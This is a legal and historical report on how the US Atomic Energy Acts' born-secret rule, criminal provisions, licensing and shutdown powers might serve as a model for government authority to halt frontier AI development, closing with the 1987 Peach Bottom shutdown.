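# The Atomic Energy Act's "born secret" rule as a model for legal authority to halt AI development

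## What the Atomic Energy Acts controlled, and what halting AI would mean

The US Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954 put nuclear technology under federal control. The 1954 Act, much amended, is still in force, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Governing Legislation* describes it as the fundamental US law on both civilian and military uses of nuclear materials. People remember the Acts mainly for the "born secret" rule (also "born classified"), under which certain nuclear information is secret from the moment it is created, whoever creates it and without any official decision. The Acts also made it a crime to hold nuclear fuel or run a reactor without the government's permission.

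Some writers on AI policy now treat the Acts as a precedent. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), for example, recommends the 1954 Act as a pattern for AI because it let a commercial industry grow under a single federal regulator. That is an argument for promoting an industry under clear rules, not for stopping one. Whether the Acts could also serve as a model for halting AI depends on what they controlled and what "halting" means.

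### From the bomb project to the two Acts

Physicists imposed the first nuclear secrecy in the United States on themselves. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, Leo Szilard and others began holding back papers on nuclear fission in 1940, and by June a committee of scientists was reviewing such papers before journals printed them. One withheld result showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, turned to heavy water, and never obtained enough of it. The Army took over the American bomb work in 1942 and ran it as the Manhattan Project, under rules that limited each worker to the information needed for the job. Those rules covered staff at private companies and universities as well as soldiers and officials.

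After the war, Congress had to decide what would replace the Army's control. In December 1945, Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a bill that would have left basic science free and restricted only related technical information. Quist writes that legislators found this line hard to draw, and that news in early 1946 of Soviet atomic espionage strengthened the case for strict control. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 that August. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a new civilian agency with five commissioners, took over from the Army on January 1, 1947.

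The 1946 Act left no room for a private nuclear industry, creating what Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, call "a virtual Government monopoly of the technology". Eight years later Congress reversed this policy, and by their account the Cold War was again the main reason. Officials feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would get ahead in civilian nuclear power. Companies had also complained at hearings in 1953 that they could make no progress without access to the data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let licensed private firms build and run reactors, although the government still owned the fuel. By August 1955 five power companies had announced plans for nuclear plants.

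The 1954 Act made the AEC responsible for building weapons, promoting nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock judge that a single agency could not do all three. Congress broke up the AEC in 1974, and its two successors opened on January 19, 1975 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of civilian nuclear plants. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the control of secret nuclear information, including decisions about what people may publish, and the new Department of Energy inherited that role in 1977.

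### Control of information and control of work

That division of labor follows a split in the statutes between controlling information and controlling material. The 1946 Act's statement of purpose lists a program for controlling scientific and technical information separately from one for "Government control of the production, ownership, and use of fissionable material". The 1954 Act keeps the two apart in the same way. Popular accounts tend to blur this distinction by putting everything under "born secret".

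The information rules restrict who may receive Restricted Data, a statutory category that roughly covers information about atomic weapons, the production of their fuel, and the use of that fuel to produce energy. The rules on work cover materials, facilities and inventions. In 1946 Congress gave the AEC ownership of all fissionable material and of every plant that could make it in bomb-sized quantities, and required a license for equipment that used it. Congress also abolished patents on inventions useful only for making the material or for weapons, and required inventors to report such discoveries to the AEC, generally within sixty days. The 1954 Act replaced the term "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material", meaning chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, and replaced the monopoly on reactors with licensing. The current text, *Atomic Energy Licenses* (2015) in the U.S. Code,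 prohibits making, acquiring, possessing, using, importing or exporting a nuclear production or utilization facility without a license.

Suppose a physicist with no government job works out a new bomb design at home. On Quist's reading, the law does not forbid her to generate Restricted Data, but it does forbid her to communicate the design to anyone not authorized to receive it. If her neighbor, who knows no secrets, acquires plutonium without permission, he has broken the law even if he tells no one.

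Congress also took care to leave room for research in its controls on atomic work. The 1946 Act banned the private manufacture of atomic weapons but not research on them, and a laboratory needed no license for research on nuclear devices. Laboratories usually did need fissionable material, however, and the AEC owned all of it. The government could therefore limit experiments by controlling the supply of that material, without a rule against the research itself.

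### What there is to halt in AI

A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models of its time. A developer creates one through a training run, in which thousands of specialized chips adjust the model's internal numbers for weeks or months until it performs well on its training examples. These numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. After the main run, developers usually do shorter rounds of training, called post-training, which can add abilities as well as refine behavior. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference.

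A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, build frontier models in the United States. They generally keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Some parts of AI development fit easily into the nuclear distinction between information and facilities. A paper describing a better training method is information, and a data center full of chips is a facility. A model's weights are harder to classify because they are both a file that an employee can copy like any document and the working product. A bomb design is only information, since anyone who reads it still has to obtain plutonium to build the bomb.

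### Five powers to halt

Halt authority is the legal power to order a developer to stop training, deploying or publishing an AI system. Lawmakers often call it a "kill switch", which suggests a single button. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that the proposals leave unclear who would press it, what it would shut off, and when. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, similarly objects that the phrase turns a problem of allocating legal authority into an engineering problem. Halt authority can be divided into five powers: to forbid publication, to stop development, to withdraw a system already in use, to take possession, and to inspect. A statute could grant any of these without the others, so this report checks each law and bill against all five.

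The born-secret rule supplies the power to forbid publication. For AI, that power could cover research papers, code, or model weights. Papers matter because better algorithms let a developer get more out of the same chips. For this reason, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) argue in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that a halt might have to restrict research on algorithms as well as access to chips. But a company under a publication ban could still train any model it liked, as long as it kept the results secret.

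Stopping development means forbidding a training run, or ordering a developer to end one. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes one version, in which governments would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing and restrict research that would make the limit easier to evade, while people could keep using existing systems. The scope of a halt depends on how development is defined. A limit on large training runs might leave a developer free to improve an existing model through post-training, so Barnett and colleagues treat training, post-training and inference as separate activities that a government may need to restrict. A draft federal bill analyzed in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) defines development broadly, as a developer's work on a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. The nearest nuclear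 equivalents are the bans on making fissionable material and on building a reactor without a license.

Withdrawal applies to a system that people are already using. The 1946 Act directed the AEC to recall material from anyone who ignored its safety standards, and made licenses to use nuclear material revocable at any time. An order to withdraw an AI model can work quickly if the model runs only on its developer's servers, since the company can cut off access. Withdrawing an open-weight model may achieve very little, because the developer can't reach the copies that other people have downloaded. This is a large part of why Barnett and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put so much weight on preventing dangerous models from being created. *The Closing Window* reaches the same view on the grounds that once a catastrophically dangerous model existed, governments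 would have to monitor even small clusters of chips capable of running it.

In 1946, Congress gave the AEC title to all fissionable material, promised the owners just compensation, and let the agency requisition uranium supplies and the land that held them. A similar law for AI would cover chips, data centers and weights. Seizing chips would resemble seizing uranium. Seizing weights would be less conclusive because other copies could remain, and officials might have to establish how many existed before a seizure would achieve much.

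Inspection belongs on the list because the other powers are hard to use without it, though it halts nothing by itself. An agency that cannot see a training run has little basis for deciding when to stop it or for knowing whether the developer obeyed. The 1946 Act let the AEC demand reports and records, and required frequent inspections of private laboratories that produced fissionable material. Barnett and colleagues list comparable measures for AI and rate how ready the technology was in 2025. They found no technical obstacle to periodic inspections of data centers or to tracking chip shipments through manufacturers, but there were no working prototypes yet of chips that could verify their own location.

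### The missing statute

No US statute was written to let the government stop a frontier model. LawAI's 2024 legal memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concluded that a robust system of oversight would almost certainly need new legislation, and Perez found in October 2026 that Congress had still enacted no law for halting AI. In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew both from everyone. The department relied on export-control powers that Bullock describes as never designed with frontier AI in mind. An executive order from the same month stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. Representative Ted Lieu was still trying to pass a shutdown bill in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

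The states have gone further than Congress, but mainly toward inspection. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires outside audits at the developer's expense. Perez reads state AI laws as generally imposing duties to report, assess or disclose, without creating a power to interrupt a running system. The gap extends beyond the United States. Only seven of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed across the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam contained binding requirements about stopping.

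If Congress applied the nuclear model to AI, the law's two parts would stop different people. A born-secret rule would bar a researcher from publishing a new training method, but a company could still use that method in private. A licensing rule would stop the company from training without a license, though it wouldn't keep the researcher from publishing. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses both tools. It offers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as one model for licensing AI development, but warns that some of the danger would come from research even under a licensing scheme.

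## Restricted Data: how information is born secret

The born-secret rule, under which nuclear information is secret from the moment someone creates it, follows from how Congress defined Restricted Data and from the powers it gave officials, who can remove information from the category but cannot widen the definition. Neither Atomic Energy Act states the rule outright. Whether someone can be punished for passing the information on depends on the Acts' criminal provisions, which are much narrower than the definition.

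### What counts as Restricted Data

In section 10 of the 1946 Act, Congress defined restricted data as "all data" about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or generating power from it. The only exception was data that the AEC had decided "may be published without adversely affecting the common defense and security". Anything else in those three areas was automatically restricted.

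Congress applied the definition to "all data", regardless of who produced the data, who paid for the work, or whether anyone thought it dangerous. If a graduate student and a weapons laboratory each calculate how to manufacture the same bomb part, both calculations are Restricted Data.

The current definition, in section 11(y) of the 1954 Act, has the same structure. The U.S. Congress added the word "design" to the part on weapons, which now covers their "design, manufacture, or utilization". It defined "design" to include the research and development data behind a plan as well as the plan itself, and it defined research and development to include "theoretical analysis", so equations on paper can count. The part on energy, which reaches furthest into civilian life, covers "the use of special nuclear material in the production of energy". Read literally, that includes a power company's notes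 on how to run its reactor.

Data can leave the category only in the three ways that section 142 of the Act provides. Officials can declassify data, after which anyone may publish them. If the Defense Department agrees, they can move data that mainly concern the military use of weapons into a category now called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, these data remain secret, but military personnel can see them with an ordinary military clearance. Officials can also move information about other countries' nuclear programs into the intelligence agencies' system. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of his history of government secrecy, points out that Congress must have regarded nuclear information from foreign countries as Restricted Data to begin with, or it would not have needed this last provision.

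Congress gave no one the power to add a fourth subject area. Senator McMahon offered this as a reassurance when he explained the bill in 1946. He argued that the AEC's power to withdraw data from the category could narrow the scope of the crime but never broaden it.

### How the burden is reversed

Most US government secrets are instead National Security Information, which is classified under rules that presidents set by executive order, currently Executive Order 13526. As Quist explains, nothing is secret under such an order until an authorized official decides that it meets the order's criteria. Restricted Data, by contrast, is secret even if no official has ever seen it, and it stays secret until someone with the right authority releases it.

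The two systems also differ in whose information they cover. An executive order protects information that the government owns, produces or controls. Quist describes Restricted Data as the only category that can include information with no government connection. He notes that a person could therefore create Restricted Data and have no right to possess it, for lack of a security clearance.

National Security Information can be declassified automatically on a set date or after a set event. The federal regulation *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (10 CFR Part 1045) forbids automatic declassification of documents containing Restricted Data, however old they are.

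The rules for Restricted Data and National Security Information also differ in enforcement. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulation *Violations*, the government may seek a court order to stop a violation of the Atomic Energy Act. For National Security Information, the regulation refers only to the requirements and sanctions of the executive order, which apply mainly to people who work for the government or who have accepted its secrecy rules in return for access. A president can also rewrite an executive order alone, whereas only Congress can change the definition of Restricted Data.

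The argument for reversing the burden is that, under the ordinary system, a discovery is unprotected until an official hears about it and acts, and by then the discoverer may have published it. According to Quist, the born-secret idea assumes that new nuclear information might be so important that the country needs immediate and absolute control over it. The drawback is that much harmless information becomes secret along with the dangerous part. In the first years after 1946, researchers often could not tell what they were free to publish or even discuss, and critics urged the AEC to issue detailed lists of what was not Restricted Data.

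### What the criminal provisions punish

The 1954 Act contains four main sections on the misuse of Restricted Data, numbered 224 to 227. Each requires a particular state of mind.

| Section | Offense | Who can commit it | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224(a) | Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone who has the data | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation |
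| 224(b) | Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone who has the data | Reason to believe someone will use the data to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation |
| 225 | Acquiring Restricted Data | Anyone | The same intent as in 224(a) |
| 226 | Tampering with Restricted Data | Anyone | The same intent as in 224(a) |
| 227 | Disclosing Restricted Data to an unauthorized person | Insiders, including former ones | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data are Restricted Data |

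Section 224 is the most important section for a private researcher. The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* applies it to anyone who has the data, "lawfully or unlawfully", and covers attempts and conspiracies. The maximum penalty is life in prison if the person intended to injure the United States or help a foreign country, and ten years and a $50,000 fine if the person only had reason to believe that this would happen. The 1946 Act had allowed the death penalty for intent to injure the United States if a jury recommended it, but Congress abolished that penalty in 1969.

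Section 225, which covers acquiring the data, contains no offense based on "reason to believe", so someone who reads a bomb design in a magazine out of curiosity does not violate it. Section 226 continues a 1946 offense against removing, altering or destroying material used in nuclear production or federally supported nuclear research. It is closer to a law against sabotage than one against publication.

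Section 227 is the strictest in one respect, because it applies even if the person neither intended nor expected harm. According to the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, it covers present and former federal employees, members of the armed forces, government contractors, nuclear license holders, and the employees of both contractors and license holders. A laboratory engineer who tells a friend about a weapon component commits this offense if she has reason to believe the information is Restricted Data, even if she is certain the friend will never repeat it. The 1946 Act had no equivalent. Congress added the section in the law that opened nuclear work to private industry, when many more people were about to see the data.

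For everyone outside that circle, sharing Restricted Data is not always a crime. Suppose the physicist from the previous section, who worked out a bomb design at home, shows it to her sister. The design is Restricted Data, and the sister is not authorized to receive it. Quist reads the Act as prohibiting any such communication, but neither part of section 224 makes it a crime unless the physicist intended harm or had reason to believe that harm or a foreign advantage would follow. The sister has committed no crime by looking, either. Other laws may still apply, because the 1954 Act expressly leaves them in force. The most obvious is the Espionage Act of 1917, the main US law against passing on defense secrets.

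Private authors are still at legal risk. "Reason to believe" is a much lower bar than intent, and the Act refers to an advantage to "any foreign nation", which could be a friendly one. An author who publishes a weapon design in a magazine on public sale would have difficulty arguing that no foreign government could benefit. The government can also strengthen its case by writing to the author to explain the danger. After such a letter, the author would find it hard to plead ignorance.

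Prosecution comes after the secret is out, so Congress also provided a way to act earlier. Under section 232, the Attorney General may ask a court for an order against anyone who, in the agency's judgment, "has engaged or is about to engage" in a violation. The court may then grant a temporary or permanent injunction. This section makes the born-secret rule a potential prior restraint, meaning a government order that stops speech before it happens. The government used it in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

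An injunction is easier to obtain than a conviction because the government does not have to persuade a jury or prove anything beyond a reasonable doubt. But section 232 authorizes injunctions only against violations of the Act, or of regulations and orders issued under it. The government therefore has to show both that a manuscript contains Restricted Data and that publishing it would be a violation, most likely of section 224(b) if the author has no government ties. The parties will argue partly about physics and partly about what the author had reason to believe.

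An AI law that copied these provisions would have the same gap. A researcher with no government ties who published a secret training method in good faith would not commit the insider offense. To convict her, prosecutors would have to show both that the method met the definition and that she had reason to believe someone would use it against the United States or to a foreign country's advantage. They might well succeed if a foreign laboratory was clearly likely to read it.

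### From dissemination to control

The information section of McMahon's original bill dealt mainly with how to spread scientific knowledge. The version Congress enacted eight months later imposed secrecy and was titled "Control of Information".

The spy scare of early 1946 did much to push Congress in this direction. The definition of restricted data entered the bill late, after the press reported a Soviet spy ring in Canada. According to Quist, Congress also doubted that the Espionage Act was strong enough to protect atomic information. He writes that Congress came to see atomic weapons, power and science as largely inseparable, which made it difficult to protect one and leave the others open. In his judgment, the resulting controls went beyond any that Congress has imposed on a subject before or since.

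The final text kept traces of the original purpose. The U.S. Congress told the AEC to control the dissemination of restricted data to protect the common defense and security, and gave it two guiding principles. One barred exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The other held that the spread of scientific and technical information "should be permitted and encouraged", because science depends on the free exchange of ideas and criticism. The AEC had to reconcile a duty to encourage publication with a definition that made nearly everything in its field secret, with little help from the statute.

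In 1954, Congress partly eased its policy on secrecy but hardly changed the definition of Restricted Data. It rewrote the principle on dissemination to mention industrial progress and public understanding as well as science, and it made declassification part of the AEC's basic policy. Quist treats these additions as the basis for officials' later release of large amounts of nuclear information.

### Did Congress mean to cover private discoveries?

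The statute's wording favors a broad reading. "All data" has no exception for private work, and the crime of communicating the data applies to anyone who has them. Congress also knew that people outside the government might make discoveries, since the patent section of the 1946 Act required inventors to report theirs to the AEC.

The same patent section can support the opposite conclusion. In it, Congress expressly required private inventors to file a report but did not forbid them to tell anyone else. Much of the rest of section 10 concerns people who get secrets from the government. Contractors and license holders, for example, had to promise not to give anyone access to restricted data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had checked that person's character, associations and loyalty. Since the government was about to own all the fissionable material in the country, members of Congress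 had little reason to imagine an independent laboratory making important discoveries about bombs. The historian Alex Wellerstein finds that the people who created the restricted data category do not seem to have foreseen how literally later officials would read it.

The textual argument seems stronger, since a court would start from the words Congress enacted, and those words contain no exception. The historical argument still has some force because it suggests that Congress never squarely decided to silence private scientists, and a judge worried about free speech could use that as a reason to read the statute narrowly. Officials have taken the broad view, and the Energy Department's regulations state explicitly that it may classify information that private parties generated without a government contract.

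### How declassification shrank the category

If officials had never used their power to release data, the 1954 definition would have made a civilian nuclear industry nearly impossible. The 1954 Act also made release easier. Under the 1946 Act, the AEC could release data only if publication would not adversely affect the common defense and security. Quist calls this a severe test, since almost any fact about reactors might help a rival a little. The 1954 standard, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, allows release when publication would pose no "undue risk", so officials can accept some risk for a larger benefit. Congress also ordered a continuous review of the data so that officials would keep looking for things to release.

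The AEC also found ways to share secrets without making them public. By December 1954 it had set up eighteen study groups in which private companies could examine reactor technology. In April 1955 it began issuing access permits, which let a company use Restricted Data on civilian applications in its own business. A new, more limited security clearance let industrial workers see the less sensitive material. According to Quist, the 1954 Act did not expressly provide for commercial access, so the AEC created the permit program under its general administrative powers.

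Officials have since removed much information from the category. The Code of Federal Regulations lists fourteen areas in which they should presume that information is unclassified, including basic science, general descriptions of how nuclear material is made, and civilian power reactors (except uranium enrichment technology). They should presume the opposite in six areas, including detailed weapon designs, the weak points of US weapons, the critical steps in producing nuclear material, and features found only in military reactors. The statute's definition still includes energy production, its third subject area, but officials have removed most of the civilian information in that area from the category.

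Declassification is not always final. Quist writes that officials once thought the Act prevented declassified data from ever becoming secret again. Regulations issued in 1998 allowed the department to treat newly generated information as Restricted Data even in a subject area it had already declassified, as long as the information had not spread widely in public. The department still has that power under the current rules.

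Restricted Data keep their legal status even if someone publishes them without permission, although the Department of Energy will consider declassifying them when the disclosure is authoritative enough. People with access must not confirm that a published claim is accurate, or even that it is secret, because the public literature on bombs contains errors and a weapons scientist's comment would help readers find them.

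### Private information under the current rules

The Department of Energy first published regulations on classifying Restricted Data in 1998. It replaced them with *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), which is based on the department's authority over Restricted Data throughout the government.

Under the current rules, the director of the department's Office of Classification decides whether new information is Restricted Data. The information must fit the statutory definition, and its release must be reasonably likely to cause undue risk to the common defense and security. The director weighs seven criteria, including whether the information would help terrorists or another country build a weapon and whether openness would benefit public discussion or economic growth. The director must also consider whether the information is already so well known that classifying it would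 damage the credibility of the classification system. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director must not classify the information.

This looks much like the ordinary system, in which an official has to decide, but the regulations presume that new information within the definition is Restricted Data until the director rules on it. A researcher therefore cannot treat the lack of a ruling as permission.

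Quist doubted that the Act allowed the 1998 version of the doubt rule. On his reading, Congress had already made the information secret, so an official could not "classify" it or decline to. The official could only determine whether it met the definition and, if it did, decide whether to release it under the statutory test. If he is right, the department has been more lenient than the law permits. That would be a problem for anyone relying on the regulations, because an agency cannot repeal part of a statute by regulation.

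Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may decide that information generated in the United States without a government contract is Restricted Data. The decision must be in writing and may not be delegated. The department must then announce it in the Federal Register, but need not reveal any details. The 1998 regulations contained a similar requirement. According to Quist, it was first used on June 26, 2001, when the Secretary ruled on privately generated information about a laser process for separating isotopes.

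Isotope separation, the step that enriches uranium, had already been a partial exception to the born-secret rule. Under procedures dating to notices published in 1967 and 1972, researchers could work openly on new separation methods until the work showed a reasonable potential for producing practical quantities of nuclear material, at which point it became secret.

The regulations don't make clear whether a private author's work is Restricted Data before the Secretary acts. The author could argue that it isn't, since the regulations require a signed decision. The government could answer that the statute made the work secret at once and that the Secretary's signature only confirms it. The regulations give each side some support, because they presume that new information is secret until an official rules on it but also describe the Secretary's decision as the act by which private information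 becomes classified.

These safeguards may also be temporary. The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), a deregulation measure issued in May, sets expiry dates for many of the department's rules. The department scheduled it to take effect on July 13, 2026, unless it drew significant adverse comments. Part 1045 would then lapse five years later unless the Secretary extended it. A lapse would remove the rule against classifying in cases of doubt, the list of subjects presumed to be open, and the requirement that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary decide in writing before the department classifies a private person's work. It would not make any nuclear information public, because the definition of Restricted Data is in the statute.

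## Ownership, licenses and shutdown orders: how the Acts controlled nuclear work

A secrecy rule does not stop anyone from working in private. Congress controlled nuclear work itself by controlling uranium, plutonium, and the plants that made or used them. It relied on government ownership in the 1946 Act and mainly on licenses in the 1954 Act.

### The monopoly of 1946

In section 5 of the 1946 Act, the U.S. Congress gave the AEC ownership of all fissionable material, including any produced later. A laboratory could keep some with the AEC's permission but could not own it. Sixty days after the Act took effect, it became a crime to possess or transfer the material without the AEC's authorization. Congress also banned importing it, exporting it, or taking part in its production abroad, so a company could not escape the rules by building a plant in another country.

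Section 4 covered the plants, and left the AEC to judge which research facilities were too small to make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private firms could still run the government's plants under contract, but they had to accept frequent inspections, follow the AEC's safety and security rules, and get permission before subcontracting any work. The President decided at least once a year how much material the plants would make.

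Under section 7, anyone who wanted to make, export or operate a device that used fissionable material needed a license, unless the purpose was research or medical treatment. Once the AEC believed that a civilian use had become practical, it had to write a report on the likely social, political, economic and international effects. The President then sent the report to Congress, and the AEC could issue no license until Congress had been in session for another ninety days, which gave members time to forbid the use by law. Even then, with narrow exceptions, a license could not cover an activity that produced more fissionable material. That condition alone probably ruled out private nuclear power, because a reactor running on uranium makes plutonium.

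The controls began at the mine. Once uranium ore was mined, nobody could buy, sell or export it without a license, except in quantities the AEC considered unimportant. The AEC could inspect private land for uranium without the owner's consent, but it needed that consent to explore for deposits.

Anyone who willfully broke the rules on material, plants or weapons faced up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. If the person meant to injure the United States, the maximum was life imprisonment, or death if a jury recommended it.

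The takeover displaced few private owners. The Manhattan Project had produced practically all of the country's fissionable material, so Congress was mostly transferring property within the government. Nationalizing AI chips or model weights today would be very different, since private companies own most of them.

### Patents and compensation

Patents conflict with government control because they publish the invention and let the inventor keep others from using it. The 1946 Act therefore banned patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones. Inventors could still patent inventions that had other uses, but a patent's owner could not enforce it against people who used the invention for those two purposes or for atomic research.

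Congress chose compulsory patent licensing for civilian uses of atomic energy. If a patent covered something essential, the AEC had to declare it "affected with the public interest". The AEC and its licensees could then use the invention for a reasonable royalty, and no court could order them to stop.

The AEC set the compensation for revoked patents and for the material, plants, ore and land it took. An owner who thought the sum too low received half of it and could sue for more. Inventors applied to a Patent Compensation Board made up of AEC employees. An inventor with no right to compensation, such as someone who had reported a new method that the law made unpatentable, could ask for an award, which the AEC was free to refuse. A federal appeals court could review awards and royalties, but it had to accept the AEC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them.

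In 1954 Congress again allowed patents on methods of producing nuclear material and kept the ban only for weapons. It limited compulsory licensing to patents that inventors applied for before September 1, 1959. It also gave inventors ninety days instead of sixty to report their discoveries, and raised the immediate payment to a dissatisfied owner from half to three quarters of the amount the AEC had set.

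Congress agreed to pay for property and patents that the government took, but neither Act promised to compensate companies for profits they lost because the law kept them out of the nuclear business, for example by barring them from building a reactor.

### Licenses under the 1954 Act

The U.S. Congress replaced the monopoly on reactors with section 101, which bans any "utilization or production facility" that does not have a license. A reactor is usually a utilization facility, and a uranium enrichment plant is a production facility. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Atomic Energy Act (including the Price-Anderson Act)*, the original wording did not mention using a facility, but the current version does.

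Congress left the exact boundary to the AEC, which decided by rule what equipment used or made enough material to matter for national defense, or could affect public health and safety. The AEC could also add a substance to the list of special nuclear materials if it found that the substance could release substantial quantities of atomic energy and that listing it served the common defense and security. The President also had to agree in writing, and the AEC then had to submit the decision to a joint committee of Congress and wait thirty days. Officials cannot add subjects to the definition of Restricted Data, but listing a new material would enlarge that category indirectly because the definition covers data on producing special nuclear material.

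Companies needed a section 103 license for a commercial plant. The AEC could issue one only after finding in writing that the type of facility had practical value. Applicants needed a useful purpose in proportion to the material they would consume. They also had to be equipped to meet the AEC's safety standards and agree to share technical data with the agency. A license lasted at most forty years, and companies under foreign ownership or control could not get one. The AEC had to refuse any license it believed would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety.

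Section 104 covered medical, demonstration and research reactors, and required the AEC to regulate them as lightly as it could. But the 1954 Act was stricter than its predecessor in one respect, because it dropped the exemption for research devices. A university now needed a license for a research reactor.

To get a license for a power plant, a company applied under oath and included technical specifications that would become part of the license. If the plant was commercial, the AEC had to notify local utilities and regulators and publish the application for four consecutive weeks. The AEC then issued a construction permit with a deadline for finishing the work. It could issue the operating license only after finding that the finished plant matched the application and would comply with the law. Each person who worked the controls needed an individual license, which the AEC could also suspend.

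Fuel required a further license, under section 53. At first the government kept title to all special nuclear material and in effect rented it out, on terms that prevented any user from building a weapon. Congress ended this arrangement in 1964 by repealing section 52, which had given the government title. Companies could then own their fuel but still needed a license to possess it, so the government could evidently control who had the material without owning it.

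The 1954 Act gave outsiders a new role in licensing. Under section 189, the AEC had to hold a hearing on granting, suspending, revoking or amending a license if anyone whose interests might be affected requested one. A federal appeals court could then review the final order. Both the company that wanted to build a reactor and a town near the planned site could use these rights.

### Suspension, revocation and takeover

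Under the 1946 Act, the AEC could revoke a license at any time, using whatever procedures it chose. Private companies were unlikely to spend large sums on a reactor under those terms. In 1954 Congress listed the grounds for revocation and required the AEC to follow the same procedures as other federal agencies.

Under section 186, the agency can revoke a company's license for a false statement in its application, for departing from the license's terms, or for breaking the Act or the agency's rules. The broadest ground is any newly discovered condition that would have justified refusing the license originally. Under section 187, the agency can also change the terms of every existing license by issuing a new rule.

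Before revoking a license, the agency must normally give the company written notice and a chance to correct the problem. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, sets this requirement but waives it if the violation was willful or if public health, interest or safety requires faster action. After revocation, the agency may take back the nuclear material at once. In cases of "extreme importance" to national defense or public safety, it may seize the material, or enter the plant and run it, before following the usual procedures. It must pay for its use of the plant.

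Section 108 gives the agency more power once Congress has declared a war or national emergency. On the wording of the section, a president's declaration is not enough. The agency may then suspend any license if it judges that the common defense and security requires it. It may also recapture nuclear material, send people into a plant to get it, or order a plant to keep running. The commissioners must make the decision themselves and may not delegate it to their staff. They must pay compensation for any damage that the recapture causes.

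Congress also recognized that a shutdown could do harm. Under section 188, after revoking a company's license, the agency can take over and operate the plant if the public needs the electricity or the government needs the plant's output. It must first consult the relevant utility regulators, and it must compensate the owner. This could matter for any technology that other people depend on, including a widely used AI system, because it lets the government remove an unfit operator without shutting the system down.

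The agency relies mainly on section 161 for everyday supervision. The section lets it set standards for possessing and using nuclear material, and issue orders about the design, location and operation of plants to protect health or minimize danger. The agency can also require reports and records, inspect licensed plants and nuclear research, and compel witnesses to testify. A federal court can hold a person who ignores a subpoena in contempt. Willfully disobeying a safety order is a crime. The 1954 text set the maximum sentence at two years in prison, or twenty if the person meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

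### The Peach Bottom shutdown, 1987–1989

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over these powers from the AEC, used them in 1987 to shut down the Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station in Pennsylvania. The Philadelphia Electric Company ran two large reactors there, Units 2 and 3, under licenses issued in 1973 and 1974.

The plant already had a poor record. An inspector saw a reactor operator apparently asleep on duty in June 1985, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). A year later the NRC criticized the plant's complacent attitude toward procedures, and the agency's top staff official wrote to the company's chairman. NRC records from the same month list a $200,000 penalty for an error in withdrawing control rods. *Nuclear Regulation*, a 1989 review by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office,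 counted eight notices of violation and $485,000 in penalties between 1970 and 1987.

On March 24, 1987, an NRC regional office received a report that operators were sleeping in the control room, and investigators quickly confirmed it. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) describes sleeping or other inattention over at least five months, particularly on the night shift, and concludes that managers either knew and condoned it or should have known. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988), a paper the agency's executive director wrote for the commissioners, adds that operators had played video games and at times left the control area unattended.

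On March 31, a week after the tip, the NRC ordered the company to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already closed for refueling, and the order required the company to keep it closed.

The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission gives the order's full title as "Order Suspending Power Operation and Order to Show Cause", and notes that it took effect as soon as the NRC issued it. The company could respond, but it had to stop operating the plant first. The Act has no single section for peacetime emergency shutdowns, so the NRC combines several sections to make an order take effect at once. The NRC's earlier *Order Modifying License Effective Immediately*, on how Peach Bottom's operators inserted control rods, relied on sections 103, 161 and 182, the last of which deals with license applications. In security orders after the attacks of September 11, 2001, NRC (2002) cited sections 161,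 182 and 186, along with a regulation that allows immediate effect when public health, safety or interest requires it.

The NRC's staff found that they no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. The NRC did not have to show that an accident was likely or that anything was wrong with the reactors. The company then had to persuade the NRC that it could run the plant safely. The born-secret rule reverses the burden of proof in a similar way.

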